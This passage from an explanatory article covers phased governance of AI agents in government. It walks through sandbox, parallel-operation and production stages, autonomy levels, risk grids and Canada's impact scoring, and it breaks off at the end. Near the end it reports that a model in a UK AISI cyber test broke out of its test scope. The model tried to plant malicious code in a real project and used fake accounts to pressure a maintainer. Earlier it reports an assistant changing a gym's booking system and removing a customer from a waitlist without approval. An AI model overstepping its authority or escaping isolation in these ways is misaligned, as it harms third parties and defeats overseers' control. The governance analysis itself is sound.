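# Phased governance of AI agents in government: proof of concept, parallel operation and production

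## What is phased governance of AI agents?

Phased governance of AI agents means applying stricter controls as an agent acts more independently and affects the public more. An organisation first tries the agent in isolation, then runs it beside the existing process, and finally puts it into full use. At a stage gate between stages, the organisation uses criteria set beforehand to decide whether the agent advances, stays where it is, goes back or stops, and records the decision. In 2026 the governments of Australia and Singapore and an American contractor published advice along these lines, some of it for AI systems in general and some specifically for agents.

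### Acting and predicting

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that no consensus definition exists, and instead lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the federal government on digital projects, includes in its definition that the agent works within assigned permissions.

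Those permissions are the agent's authority, meaning what it may do, such as read, write, send or pay. Its autonomy is how far it chooses and carries out its steps without a person directing or approving them. An agent can have high autonomy but limited authority, as in IMDA's example of a software agent that searches and reads any file on its own initiative but cannot change one.

Ramki Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in the Public Sector*, compares two systems for reviewing permits, one that only analyses applications and one that also acts on them. In the older system, a model flags applications likely to need extra review, and a member of staff looks at them and decides. The newer system works out which reviews an application needs, sends it to the environmental or zoning specialists, asks the applicant for missing documents, books the inspection and keeps everybody informed.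 A person still approves or refuses the permit, but by then the system has already done several things that take up the applicant's time or money.

Between March and October 2025, Seattle tested CivCheck, a commercial tool that reads construction-permit applications and flags missing documents and building-code violations. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes four past applications that the tool flagged for lacking a topographic survey. Projects of that kind typically need one, but staff had used their discretion to waive it. One site, for instance, had steep slopes, but the work stayed inside an existing basement. Because CivCheck only flags problems, the result was four harmless discrepancies in a comparison. An agent with authority to write to applicants could have led four people to pay for surveys they did not need.

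In the June follow-up article *Governing Agentic AI*, Krishnamurthy (2026) calls a wrong or unauthorised step of this kind an "action hallucination", to distinguish it from a wrong answer. IMDA warns that a mistake in one step can carry over into later steps and grow, and that agents work so fast that people struggle to catch a bad action before it does harm.

*Raleigh moves AI agents into city services* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Raleigh, North Carolina, tested an IT support agent for city employees from February to April 2026 and deployed it in May. By August, the city was resolving nearly half of its IT support requests without a person. Raleigh also plans to offer agents to residents, including for permitting.

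Suppose a city receives 1,000 permit applications a month and wants an agent to do the routine work. The agent reads each application, decides which specialists must see it, emails the applicant about missing documents and books inspections in the city's calendar. Permit officers still decide whether to approve or refuse each application. The city is invented, and all figures for it are illustrative.

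### The principle and its three stages

Krishnamurthy argues that the rigour of governance "must scale with public impact and system autonomy", so the city should tighten its controls as its agent gains autonomy and has more effect on the public. Light controls are enough for a trial in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from live systems and real consequences, but not for an agent that makes decisions about people's livelihoods or rights.

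Krishnamurthy leads data analytics at REI Systems, a contractor that sells to US federal agencies. REI Systems published the white paper on 11 February 2026 and, on its last page, invites agencies to get in touch for help designing a framework. The company therefore gains if agencies conclude that their current controls are inadequate, which is a reason for some caution about the paper's more alarming passages. The paper reports no trial of the framework, and its examples name no real agency. The principle is fairly conventional. DTA's *Agentic AI addendum* recommends safeguards proportionate to how far an agency adopts and uses agents, and the World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) recommends safeguards that expand with an agent's operational scope.

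Krishnamurthy sets out three stages, each a period during which the agent works under fixed limits on where it runs, what data it can access and whom it can affect.

| Stage | Environment | Data | Public impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | Isolated sandbox | Simulated or anonymised | Zero |
| Experimentation | Parallel operation | Real, with protections | Limited or indirect |
| Production | Fully integrated | "Simulated/Anonymized" (as printed) | Direct and significant |

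A proof of concept is a short trial to find out whether the agent can do the task at all. Parallel operation means running it on real cases beside the existing process while people still make the decisions. Production is full use of the agent in the organisation's normal operations.

The figure's data entry for production lists simulated applications, which can't be right. An agent working on these cannot have a direct and significant effect on real applicants, and the paper's controls for this stage, such as automated checks that block the use of corrupted data, make sense only for live data. The wording is identical to the entry for the proof of concept, so it is probably a copying error. A template based on the figure would need to list live data for production.

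If the permit agent wrongly demands a survey in 2% of cases (again, an illustrative figure), the effect of that fault depends on the stage. The city starts in a sandbox with 200 old applications, names removed, where the fault produces about four bad drafts that no applicant sees. In parallel operation, on a full month of 1,000 applications, it produces about 20 bad recommendations, which permit officers can compare with their own decisions. In production, it produces about 20 wrong letters a month, and some of the people who get them will pay for a survey before anybody notices the error. The error rate is the same throughout, but the mistakes affect different people, so the controls increase from a simple log of the agent's actions in the sandbox to a shutdown switch and a route of appeal in production.

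### Two different middle stages

Australia's DTA (2026) also divides the path into three stages: proof of concept, pilot and production. Its *AI transition stages and dimensions*, part of guidance released on 11 March, covers AI systems generally. The first and last stages are close to Krishnamurthy's. The Australian proof of concept uses synthetic data, and the agency expects some failures. In production, the system runs on full live data and failures must be rare.

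The middle stages differ. In Krishnamurthy's version, people still decide every case. In the white paper's permit example, one agent sorts applications by complexity and routes them, a second checks them against the zoning code, and a human reviewer considers both recommendations and makes the final decision. In the Australian pilot, real users rely on the system in a limited or controlled setting, and DTA counts citizens as well as staff among those users. DTA's example is a document tool for a small group of policy officers in one division, but its definition would also cover a chatbot that answers questions from residents of a single suburb.

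The Australian kind of middle stage is best given its own name, a limited live pilot. In such a pilot, an agency uses an agent's output or actions for real, but only on a restricted set of people, cases or tasks. Running the agent in parallel would show the invented city how often the agent and the permit officers agree. It wouldn't show whether applicants understand the agent's emails or how they respond, because nobody receives them. To learn that, the city has to let the agent email some applicants, say 50 with simple projects, who would then bear its errors. Fifty cases are also too few to reveal an uncommon fault reliably. With a 2% error rate, the chance that all 50 go through without a wrong email is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. The city would therefore do well to run both, with parallel operation first.

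Seattle has taken roughly this route with CivCheck, although CivCheck is a checking tool and not an agent. The city first tested it outside production on 29 past applications, where it found 87% of the staff-identified errors that it was set up to look for. Staff then used it alongside their normal work on 57 active applications and agreed with it about 92% of the time. The City of Seattle recommends an opt-in pilot in production as the next step. Applicants would use the tool themselves before submitting their applications for the normal review.

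Seattle's report uses "pilot" for both the finished test and the proposed one. This usage is common but unhelpful, because an official who hears that an agent is "in pilot" cannot tell whether any member of the public is exposed to its mistakes, and legal duties can depend on the label. It is more useful to ask who acts on the agent's output. Parallel operation still carries some risk, since an officer who sees the agent's recommendation before deciding may simply follow it. Seattle's reviewers reduced this risk by doing their own review before looking at CivCheck's results. Krishnamurthy's table rates the public impact of this stage as limited or indirect, which seems right.

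### The case for moving in steps

One argument for phasing is that it saves money, because early trials are cheap and many ideas fail. DTA's *Context and principles* states that around 80% of AI projects never reach production. DTA does not name the research behind this figure, which covers all kinds of AI projects in all industries, so it is only a rough guide. But if it is roughly right, and an agency built production-grade controls around every prototype, most of that work would go to systems that never reach production.

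The other argument for phases is that they limit the harm from problems that testing misses. IMDA recommends a gradual rollout because organisations can't anticipate every risk of an agent. They can limit their exposure by restricting who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, restricted all three when it introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025. Only its own employees could use the assistants, the assistants could not connect to outside tools, and they were allowed only on systems that held less sensitive data and were not critical infrastructure. During that phase, GovTech built central logging and a controlled route to approved tools. The next phase, which was just beginning when IMDA described it in mid-2026, extends the assistants to developers in other agencies and later to contractors.

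GovTech also loosened its approval requirements because the people who approved the assistants' actions were getting too many requests. It let users choose a sandbox in which the assistant could run some commands without asking. Stricter governance therefore doesn't have to mean more approvals if isolation provides the same protection. The case is at best suggestive evidence for phasing, because IMDA's account includes no count of errors or incidents, and programmers who chose a coding tool are in a very different position from applicants who need a permit.

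Phasing is meant to avoid two opposite errors, both of which are on DTA's list of reasons why AI projects stall. An agency can demand so much at the outset that no experiment starts, which DTA calls a "risk avoidance mindset". Or it can neglect data and privacy controls, leaving a prototype that is unfit for real use however well it performs. The second error is at its worst when an experiment gradually enters daily service with its sandbox-level controls still in place. Agencies still need to plan ahead while controls are light. Lucy Poole, a deputy chief executive at DTA, advises them to settle from the first day who will use the system, which decisions it will inform and what evidence would justify scaling it up.

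Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, found that public bodies rely on separate compliance units and occasional approvals, whereas agents need continuous supervision. A stage gate is an occasional approval. The invented city's agent might pass its last gate in March and behave differently in June because the supplier has updated the model or the council has changed the zoning code. Phased governance therefore offers the public little protection after launch unless it includes later checks. IMDA recommends that organisations define in advance which changes trigger a new review, and Krishnamurthy's production stage includes continuous monitoring.

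The stage alone does not determine how strict the controls should be. In the June article, Krishnamurthy writes that governance must scale with a system's maturity, which differs slightly from the white paper's principle. The two have similar effects for a single agent moving toward full use, because each stage exposes more people, but they can lead to different controls for different agents at the same stage. Raleigh's IT agent is in production, and when it fails, an employee waits longer for help. A permit agent in production could delay the construction of someone's house. The white paper accounts for this by adding controls at every stage for high-risk systems, so an agency has to work out how independent its agent is and how badly it could hurt people before it can say what any stage requires.

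## How are an agent's autonomy and public impact assessed?

An agent's stage, autonomy and public impact are separate variables. An agent that refuses permits affects nobody while it processes old applications in a sandbox, but the city should still rate its impact as high because the rating is based on the job the agent will do in production. If the city rated the agent's current effect on the public instead, every sandbox trial would score low, and nobody would have prepared the appeals process that applicants will need later.

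Autonomy can also fall from one stage to the next. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, accept that an agent with no human involvement may be reasonable in a closed environment, where its actions cannot affect the outside world. The city could let its agent run freely in the sandbox and then require an officer's approval for every step in production. The city would then learn less from the sandbox, because it would not have tested the approval process there.

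### Capability, authority and autonomy

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) classifies agents by their role, autonomy, predictability and context. Its sequel, *AI Agents in Action* (2026), is a playbook for organisations that deploy agents, and much of it is about authority. According to its foreword, organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what they should authorise it to do. Besides permissions to read, write or pay, the playbook includes two broader kinds of authority: representational authority to act on the organisation's behalf, and decisional authority to make binding commitments. The permit agent needs representational authority to email an applicant in the city's name, and would need decisional authority to issue a permit.

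Autonomy and authority need separate ratings because an agency reduces authority by removing a permission and autonomy by adding an approval step. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs without supervision. Requiring a person to approve each calculation would add work but little safety, whereas approvals matter a great deal for an agent with many tools.

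Documents use different terms for an agent's authority, which can mislead anyone who compares ratings. IMDA calls it "action-space" and gives "capabilities" as a synonym, whereas the World Economic Forum distinguishes capability from authority. The Forum's usage is better for this purpose, because the model inside the permit agent can surely write a refusal letter, but the assessment needs to establish whether the city's systems would let it send one.

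For the same reason, an assessor should count the permissions the software enforces and ignore limits that appear only in the agent's instructions. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends building human approval into the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. If the permit agent is told not to send email but has a working password for the mail server, the city should assess it as an agent that can send email.

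### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy scales are much older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later success. It rates agents on the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which are named after the role left to the user.

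| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan; takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work; asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone; stops for obstacles and consequential actions | Approves, rejects, supplies passwords |
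| 5 | Observer | Makes all decisions; works around obstacles | Reads the logs; uses an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with one agent that is asked at every level to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report. They call autonomy a design decision because the agent has the same model, tools and abilities at every level. The city can also choose its agent's level. At level 2, the agent might share a batch of applications with an officer, who could take any of them back. At level 4, it would route them all and stop only for cases such as a plot that lies in two zones.

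The scale does not measure an agent's effect on the public. Its "user" is whoever gives the agent its task, which in the city means the permit officer, not the applicant. An officer can wrongly refuse a permit with the help of a level 1 agent, and a level 5 agent might only tidy an archive, so an agency needs a separate rating for impact.

Autonomy is also hard to measure. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which testers first give the agent a task without any help. If it reaches a set success rate, the testers rate it at level 5. Otherwise they repeat the task with approvals, then with advice, and so on until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. However, an agent can fail alone either because its developer built it to stop and ask or because it isn't good enough. Both agents could end up with a low level, but the incompetent one might carry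 on in live service without asking anybody. An assessor should therefore also record when the agent stops.

IMDA cites the same scale but lists only four degrees of human involvement, with no separate level for the consultant. Its third degree corresponds roughly to level 4 in the table, so comparing ratings requires knowing which scale each one uses.

### Singapore's risk factors

IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely something is to go wrong and how severe the result would be. Version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026 and updated in June, lists factors for both.

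The impact factors are how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, the scope of its actions, and how easily people can reverse them. Scope covers both the number of possible actions and whether the agent can change data or only read it. The likelihood factors include autonomy, the complexity of the task, and exposure to outside systems. This version adds two more likelihood factors, the complexity of the system and the use of an agent from an external supplier.

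Autonomy therefore counts only towards likelihood. An agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable and so more likely to make a mistake, but the harm depends on what the mistake allows to happen. Access to outside systems counts towards both likelihood and impact, because an agent that reads the web may pick up malicious instructions there, and one that sends data to other companies may leak it.

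IMDA gives scheduling a meeting as an example of an easily reversed action and contrasts it with emailing people outside the organisation. The permit agent does both. The city cannot unsend an email that wrongly asks for a survey. Although the city can rebook an inspection, an applicant who took the morning off work has still lost that time, so even scheduling is not always fully reversible.

The framework has no weights or scores, so two teams could assess the same agent and reach different conclusions. In one of its case studies, Dayos, which sells agent software for business systems, turned similar factors into a rule. It scored every type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step, then sorted the requests into three tiers. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, subject to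 regular audits of a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

Dayos rated each job separately instead of giving the whole agent one rating, and the city would do well to copy this. The boundaries between tiers need care, because Dayos puts "access requests" in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, and one request could be both. The case study contains no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

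### Canada's impact score

Canada's federal government scores impact numerically. Departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire, for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. The current version, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77 points.

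Twenty of the risk questions, worth up to 52 points, concern effects on people and the environment. They cover rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health and economic interests, as well as how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed. Another sixteen, worth up to 55 points, concern data, including personal information and security classification. The remaining risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, such as whether people can challenge a decision.

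A department's risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, determine which of four levels applies. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (in practice, 62 of the 77) first deducts 15% from its risk score. The requirements in the last two columns below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood before the June 2025 amendments. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, those amendments strengthened transparency, testing and senior accountability. Under the current rules, human involvement still increases with the level.

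| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects | Final decision (older text) | Approval to operate (older text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | System may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | System may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must decide | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

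Other duties also increase with each level. In the older text, a department needed no public notice at level I, a plain-language notice at level II, and both a notice and published documentation about the system from level III. Staff training ranged from none at level I to recurring courses, with proof of completion, at level IV. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* states the current rule for expert review: at least one expert at levels II and III, and at least two at level IV, who must produce at least two independent reports. Four levels allow duties to increase more gradually than the single "high-impact" category in US federal policy does.

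However, adding up the points can hide a severe effect. A system that scored the maximum on every impact question and on the question about the type of decision, but zero on everything else, would have 60 of the 169 points, or 36%. That would make it a level II system, with "moderate impact". This is an extreme case, since no real project would score zero on all the other questions, but a project with the most severe possible effects on people still needs about 25 more points from other areas to reach level III.

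The discount for mitigation can also have a perverse result near the boundary between two levels. Suppose the permit agent refuses applications and scores 90 points (an illustrative figure). That is 53% of the maximum and puts it at level III. If the city also earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the agent drops to level II. Under the older text, the city's promise of other safeguards would then have removed one of the most important ones, the requirement that a person make the final decision.

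### Does self-scoring invite low scores?

Under the directive, the senior official responsible for a programme is also responsible for completing its assessment. This official has a reason to prefer a low level, because each higher level requires more work. The Government of Canada suggests allowing one to three months for peer review alone.

A department can also get a low score without misreporting anything, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever they don't know an answer. Departments should complete the first assessment at the beginning of the design phase, when they know least about the system. A second assessment just before production should correct any mistakes, but by then the department has built the system around the duties of the earlier level. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer and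 would at least encourage departments to find out.

The directive covers only systems in production, and departments must publish their final results before they launch one. Peer reviewers check the department's answers against the available documents and confirm the level. If they find a discrepancy, they should go no further until the department has dealt with it. But level I projects need no peer review, so a project that a department wrongly places at level I does not go to the reviewers who would be likely to notice the error.

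One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning system that helps manage the employment insurance workload. The department gave it 30 points and rated it level I, so it needed neither a peer review nor a public notice. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* allowed a maximum of 126 risk points. If the department used that version, the system scored 24%, and three more points would have put it at level II. The score may be correct, since files with disputed issues go to officers. But an outsider can only recalculate the total and must rely on the department for most of the answers.

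To remedy this, independent assessors could re-score a random sample of projects, including some from level I. If their scores were consistently higher than the departments' own, the incentive would have had an effect. The assessors would have to use the same version of the questionnaire as the departments because, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the government has repeatedly revised the criteria and the scoring. For example, the section about the system had one question, worth no points, in the older version and now has nine, worth up to 17 points.

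### The permit agent on a grid

A city can make a first assessment of its agent by rating autonomy and impact as low, medium or high and looking up the result on a grid, without answering 106 questions. The city and the grid below are invented, but the grid's bottom row follows Canada's older rule that a person must decide when the impact is high.

| Public impact | Low autonomy: an officer approves each action | Medium autonomy: the agent asks only in set cases | High autonomy: officers only watch |
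|---|---|---|---|
| Low: officers can fix errors before applicants notice | Light | Light | Standard |
| Medium: errors cost applicants time or money | Standard | Standard | Strict |
| High: errors cost applicants a permit | Strict | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Light controls consist of a log and occasional spot checks. Standard controls add a notice to applicants, weekly checks of a sample and a quick way to get errors corrected. Strict controls add a formal appeal and a review by outside experts before launch.

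Suppose the agent only drafts a summary when an officer asks for one, and the officer reads it beside the full application. The agent's autonomy and public impact are then both rated low, and light controls are enough. This holds only while the officer keeps reading the full application. If the officer relies on the summary alone and it omits a neighbour's right of way, the applicant may get the wrong decision.

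In another version, the agent routes applications to the environmental or zoning specialists and asks an officer only when it is unsure, so its autonomy is medium. Its impact is also medium, because a wrong choice can delay building work for weeks but the city can still send the application to the right desk. For this combination, the grid requires standard controls.

A version that refuses permits might have the same autonomy as the routing agent, asking an officer only about unusual cases, but its impact is high, and that combination is not allowed under the grid. The city could still let the agent draft refusals for an officer to accept or reject. This lowers the autonomy but leaves the impact high, so strict controls apply.

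Now suppose that the city also lets the routing agent change an application's status to "incomplete". In this city, an application marked incomplete loses its place in the queue and expires after 30 days unless the applicant responds, so the agent can now in effect refuse a permit. If the agent handles 1,000 applications a month and is wrong in 2% of cases (an illustrative figure), it previously sent about 20 a month to the wrong desk. With the new permission, it might remove some of those 20 applicants from the queue. The agent's model, instructions and autonomy haven't changed, but it has moved from "standard" to "not allowed".

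The city can solve this by withdrawing the permission and having the agent leave a note for an officer instead. It can also keep the permission and have an officer confirm each change of status, which requires strict controls and more work. Either way, the new permission has to trigger a new assessment. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state an agent's maximum level of autonomy, and they give a new tool for manipulating a database as an example of a change that could invalidate one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* likewise calls for an updated assessment after a significant modification. A single extra permission may not look significant to the person who grants it, so it is better to reassess the agent after every new permission to write, send or pay.

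If the city gave the whole agent one rating, it would have to base that rating on the agent's most dangerous permission to be safe, and even harmless summaries would then need strict controls. It can avoid this by rating each action separately, as Dayos did, or by dividing the work among several agents. IMDA recommends dividing the work for OpenClaw, with narrow rules for each agent and no single agent that can do everything.

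### Gradual movement between tiers

Both the grid and the Canadian levels work best when changes are visible, such as a new permission. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, object that fixed categories miss many gradual changes. They cite credit scoring algorithms that began as tools to support decisions but in effect came to make them, as human reviewers deferred to the algorithms more and more. This can happen without any new feature or permission to prompt a reassessment. A recommendation algorithm that starts in a low-risk category may also gradually behave in riskier ways as its training data changes.

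Engin and Hand want organisations to track three dimensions continuously. Decision authority is who actually makes the decision, whether a person, the system or both. It differs from permission, since a system permitted only to advise can gain decision authority if everyone follows its advice. Process autonomy is how far the system operates without human intervention. Accountability is how responsibility is divided, including what happens when a person wants to contest a result.

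They identify thresholds along these dimensions at which oversight should change. One is when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. Another is when a system moves from recommending to deciding. A hospital could watch for this by auditing how often clinicians override a diagnostic tool, how the tool responds to unexpected inputs, and how responsibility passes between technical and medical staff.

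Suppose the permit agent drafts 100 refusals a month, and officers reject 12 of them in January but only 2 in June. The drop could mean that the agent has improved or that officers have stopped reading the drafts carefully. The city could find out which by having officers decide a sample of applications before they see the agent's drafts. If they approve many of the applications that the agent drafted refusals for, the agent has gained decision authority that the city did not intend to give it.

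This need for interpretation is a weakness of the proposal. Engin and Hand acknowledge that a system's position on each dimension is difficult to quantify and that standard methods of measurement do not yet exist. They support their approach with argument and examples, but did not test it in an organisation. They also warn against changing the thresholds too often, because the people who have to follow the rules would be unsure what was required of them.

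*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single risk tier may contain both a predictive policing model and an assistant for hospital triage. These differ in how well anyone can explain their results, how bias enters them and who is accountable for them. An official can use the tier to decide how much scrutiny a system needs, but it gives little help with what to look for.

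Tiers are still worth having, and Engin and Hand would keep them as a baseline. An official can see at a glance what a level III system requires, and an auditor can check whether it has expert review and whether a person makes the final decision. A profile that moves along three dimensions is much harder to audit unless someone has decided beforehand which values are unacceptable. Canada's levels are already cut-offs on a continuous score, and departments have to update their assessments on a schedule, so the system is less rigid than the critique might suggest. But it can still miss changes in officers' behaviour between updates.

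The city could add a trigger to its grid. If officers reject fewer than 3% of the drafted refusals for two months in a row, the city would have them decide a sample of cases without seeing the drafts. If the sample shows that they have been approving the agent's work without properly checking it, the city would rate the agent's autonomy as medium, whatever the written procedure requires. For an agent that drafts refusals, that rating changes the result from "strict" to "not allowed", and the city would have to stop using the drafts until officers are making the decisions again.

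## What does a proof of concept require, and what can it show?

DTA lists the outcome of a proof of concept as "proof of feasibility". That is enough for an agency to decide whether the idea has merit, but it doesn't mean the agent is ready for the public. Before the trial, the agency should check whether the job needs an agent at all.

### Does the job need an agent?

Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) includes an optional ten-item screening checklist for New South Wales government agencies. The more items apply, the stronger the case for an agent, though there is no pass mark. Six items describe the work: it takes several dependent steps, relies on constantly changing data, requires searching large amounts of scattered information, starts from free text or speech, follows unpredictable paths, and involves several specialists. The other four are high volume, measurable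 goals, a process that runs with little human intervention, and a need for unprompted follow-up questions. If only a few items apply, Digital NSW suggests simpler automation or a chatbot.

The invented city's permit agent meets about eight of the ten criteria. The doubtful two are constantly changing data and large-scale search, since an application rarely changes after submission and fits in one folder. The result is different if the city screens each task separately. Booking an inspection after an officer has approved the plans follows fixed rules, so an ordinary script could do it. In Digital NSW's comparison, a script tends to break when the rules change, and staff have to repair it. An agent that goes wrong takes incorrect actions or runs up unexpected costs, and it needs monitoring while it runs and a way to shut it off.

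The checklist assesses how well an agent suits the work, but not the risk. None of the ten items covers what happens to a person when the agent makes a mistake, and high volume counts in an agent's favour even though it exposes more people to its mistakes. An agency therefore also needs the impact rating.

Another possibility is to drop the task. Joint guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from allied countries advises organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, because this may be less risky than giving them to an agent. If the city's agent would be chasing applicants for a form that no specialist reads, the city should abolish the form.

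### The controls, from intake to deletion

Krishnamurthy calls governance at this stage "lightweight and enabling", but the list of controls is fairly long. The first is a short risk assessment, to identify any sensitive data or high-impact job before the trial begins. For the permit agent, one page would be enough, stating what the agent will read, which tools it will have and what it would do in production.

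The team then writes down how the agent should behave and where its autonomy ends. An agent given only a goal may reach it in a way nobody wanted. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. A permit agent told to shorten the queue might similarly mark applications incomplete. Written limits don't themselves stop such behaviour, but writing them makes the city think about it, and reviewers can check the agent's behaviour against them.

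Success and failure criteria also have to be set before the results are known. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on an agent can search the results for a measure on which the agent did well. The city might require the agent to find 90% of missing documents and to demand an unnecessary survey in no more than 2% of cases (both figures are illustrative). It could also decide that a single attempt by the agent to open records unrelated to the application ends the trial, however good the other results are.

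Isolation keeps the agent's mistakes from having real effects. Krishnamurthy requires an "air-gapped" sandbox, with no connection to production systems. The city could give its agent a copy of the inspection calendar and a dummy mail server that stores messages without delivering them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) adds that testers should limit the agent's permissions, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. This guidance is for riskier trials, particularly tests of agents' hacking abilities, but these steps are cheap enough for a city to copy.

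Krishnamurthy also wants a log of every attempt to access data, with an immediate flag on unauthorised queries. Without it, reviewers could miss that the agent reached a correct answer improperly. The permit agent might correctly report a missing drainage plan after reading the neighbour's confidential file, and the draft letter would show no sign of this. The Australian Government's standard for agents requires agencies to check whether an agent chooses the right tool and passes it accurate information, which they can hardly do without a log.

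Experts then review every output for accuracy and for whether the agent kept to its mandate. Suppose the agent handles 200 test applications and, in one of them, writes a letter telling somebody to demolish a legal extension. If reviewers read a random tenth of the letters, they have a 90% chance of missing that one. Full review is practical because the trial is small. At 15 minutes each (an illustrative figure), reviewing 200 applications takes 50 hours, whereas reviewing the city's full caseload would take 250 hours every month.

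Outputs stay in quarantine, where nobody else can use them, until the experts have finished checking them. Quarantine matters even for an agent without tools. Krishnamurthy's example at this stage is an agent that compares draft legislation with existing law and summarises what the draft would cost. The agent can't send anything, but without quarantine an official could paste an unchecked cost estimate into a minister's briefing.

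The last control is automatic deletion of all test data as soon as testing ends, so that no forgotten copy remains in a sandbox. Taken literally, this goes too far, because the city could not repeat the same test after the supplier updates the model or re-examine a disputed result. Digital NSW also lists the state's records law among the relevant legislation, so an agency has to check what it must keep. A sensible version would delete the applications but keep the scores, the reviewers' notes and a log with personal details removed.

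### Synthetic, de-identified or real applications?

The advice on test data is inconsistent. DTA's table specifies synthetic data for a proof of concept because of privacy and data governance risks. Yet in the example on the same page, an agency tests a summarising tool on historical case files. The example mentions redaction only for the later pilot, so the agency seems to add this protection after it is first needed. Krishnamurthy allows de-identified data, provided that the team uses only what is necessary and keeps an inventory of its sources.

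Synthetic applications protect privacy but contain only the difficulties that their author thought of. If the city generates them from its building code, every steep site in the set will require a topographic survey. The set will not include a case like Seattle's basement project, where staff sensibly waived the survey, or a form and drawing that give different floor areas. An agent could do well on such a set and then struggle with ordinary real applications. Krishnamurthy lists the representativeness of test data as a particular concern for high-risk systems.

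Real files contain these difficulties, but also names, phone numbers, floor plans and perhaps medical details in an application for a wheelchair ramp. If the supplier hosts the agent's model, a file's contents leave the city's systems whenever the agent reads it. A leak of 200 real floor plans would affect 200 households. Krishnamurthy rates the public impact of this stage as zero, which may be true of the agent's actions but not of such a leak.

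Permit applications are especially awkward to de-identify. An application without a name still has an address, and in many places anyone can look up who owns a property. If the city invents a new address, the agent can't find the plot on the zoning map, so the test loses one of its main tasks. The city could reassign each application to another plot with similar zoning and terrain, but somebody would have to do that by hand.

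A reasonable compromise is to use synthetic applications while setting up the tools and de-identified ones for the scored test, with some rare cases added. If the city selects only applications that reached a decision, it leaves out everyone who gave up halfway, who may be the people an agent would serve worst.

### What "light-touch" governance may relax

DTA describes governance of a proof of concept as light-touch and permits "risk-based exemptions", but in the same entry it requires compliance with the federal government's protective security policy, information security manual and AI assurance rules. It also says every activity on the way to production must comply with Australian law. The exemptions therefore can't cover security, privacy or legal duties.

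DTA doesn't specify what they can cover, but the rest of its table gives a fair idea. An agency can use a short-term contract, simulate the connections to other systems and build something it expects to throw away. It must still check the vendor and settle who owns the intellectual property. The city could therefore sign a three-month contract without the detailed exit plan that production would require, but it would still have to decide at this stage whether the supplier may train its models on applicants' floor plans.

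Similarly, Digital NSW wants a named owner for every agent but tells agencies to match the owner's duties to the risk and avoid unnecessary delays during experiments. As a rule of thumb, the city can relax a control if its absence would only waste the project's own time or money, but should keep any control whose absence could hurt someone outside the project.

### How isolation fails

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a serious failure of this kind in July 2026. It had given several models a cyber security challenge on a simulated network. AISI (2026) reported in October that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of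 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

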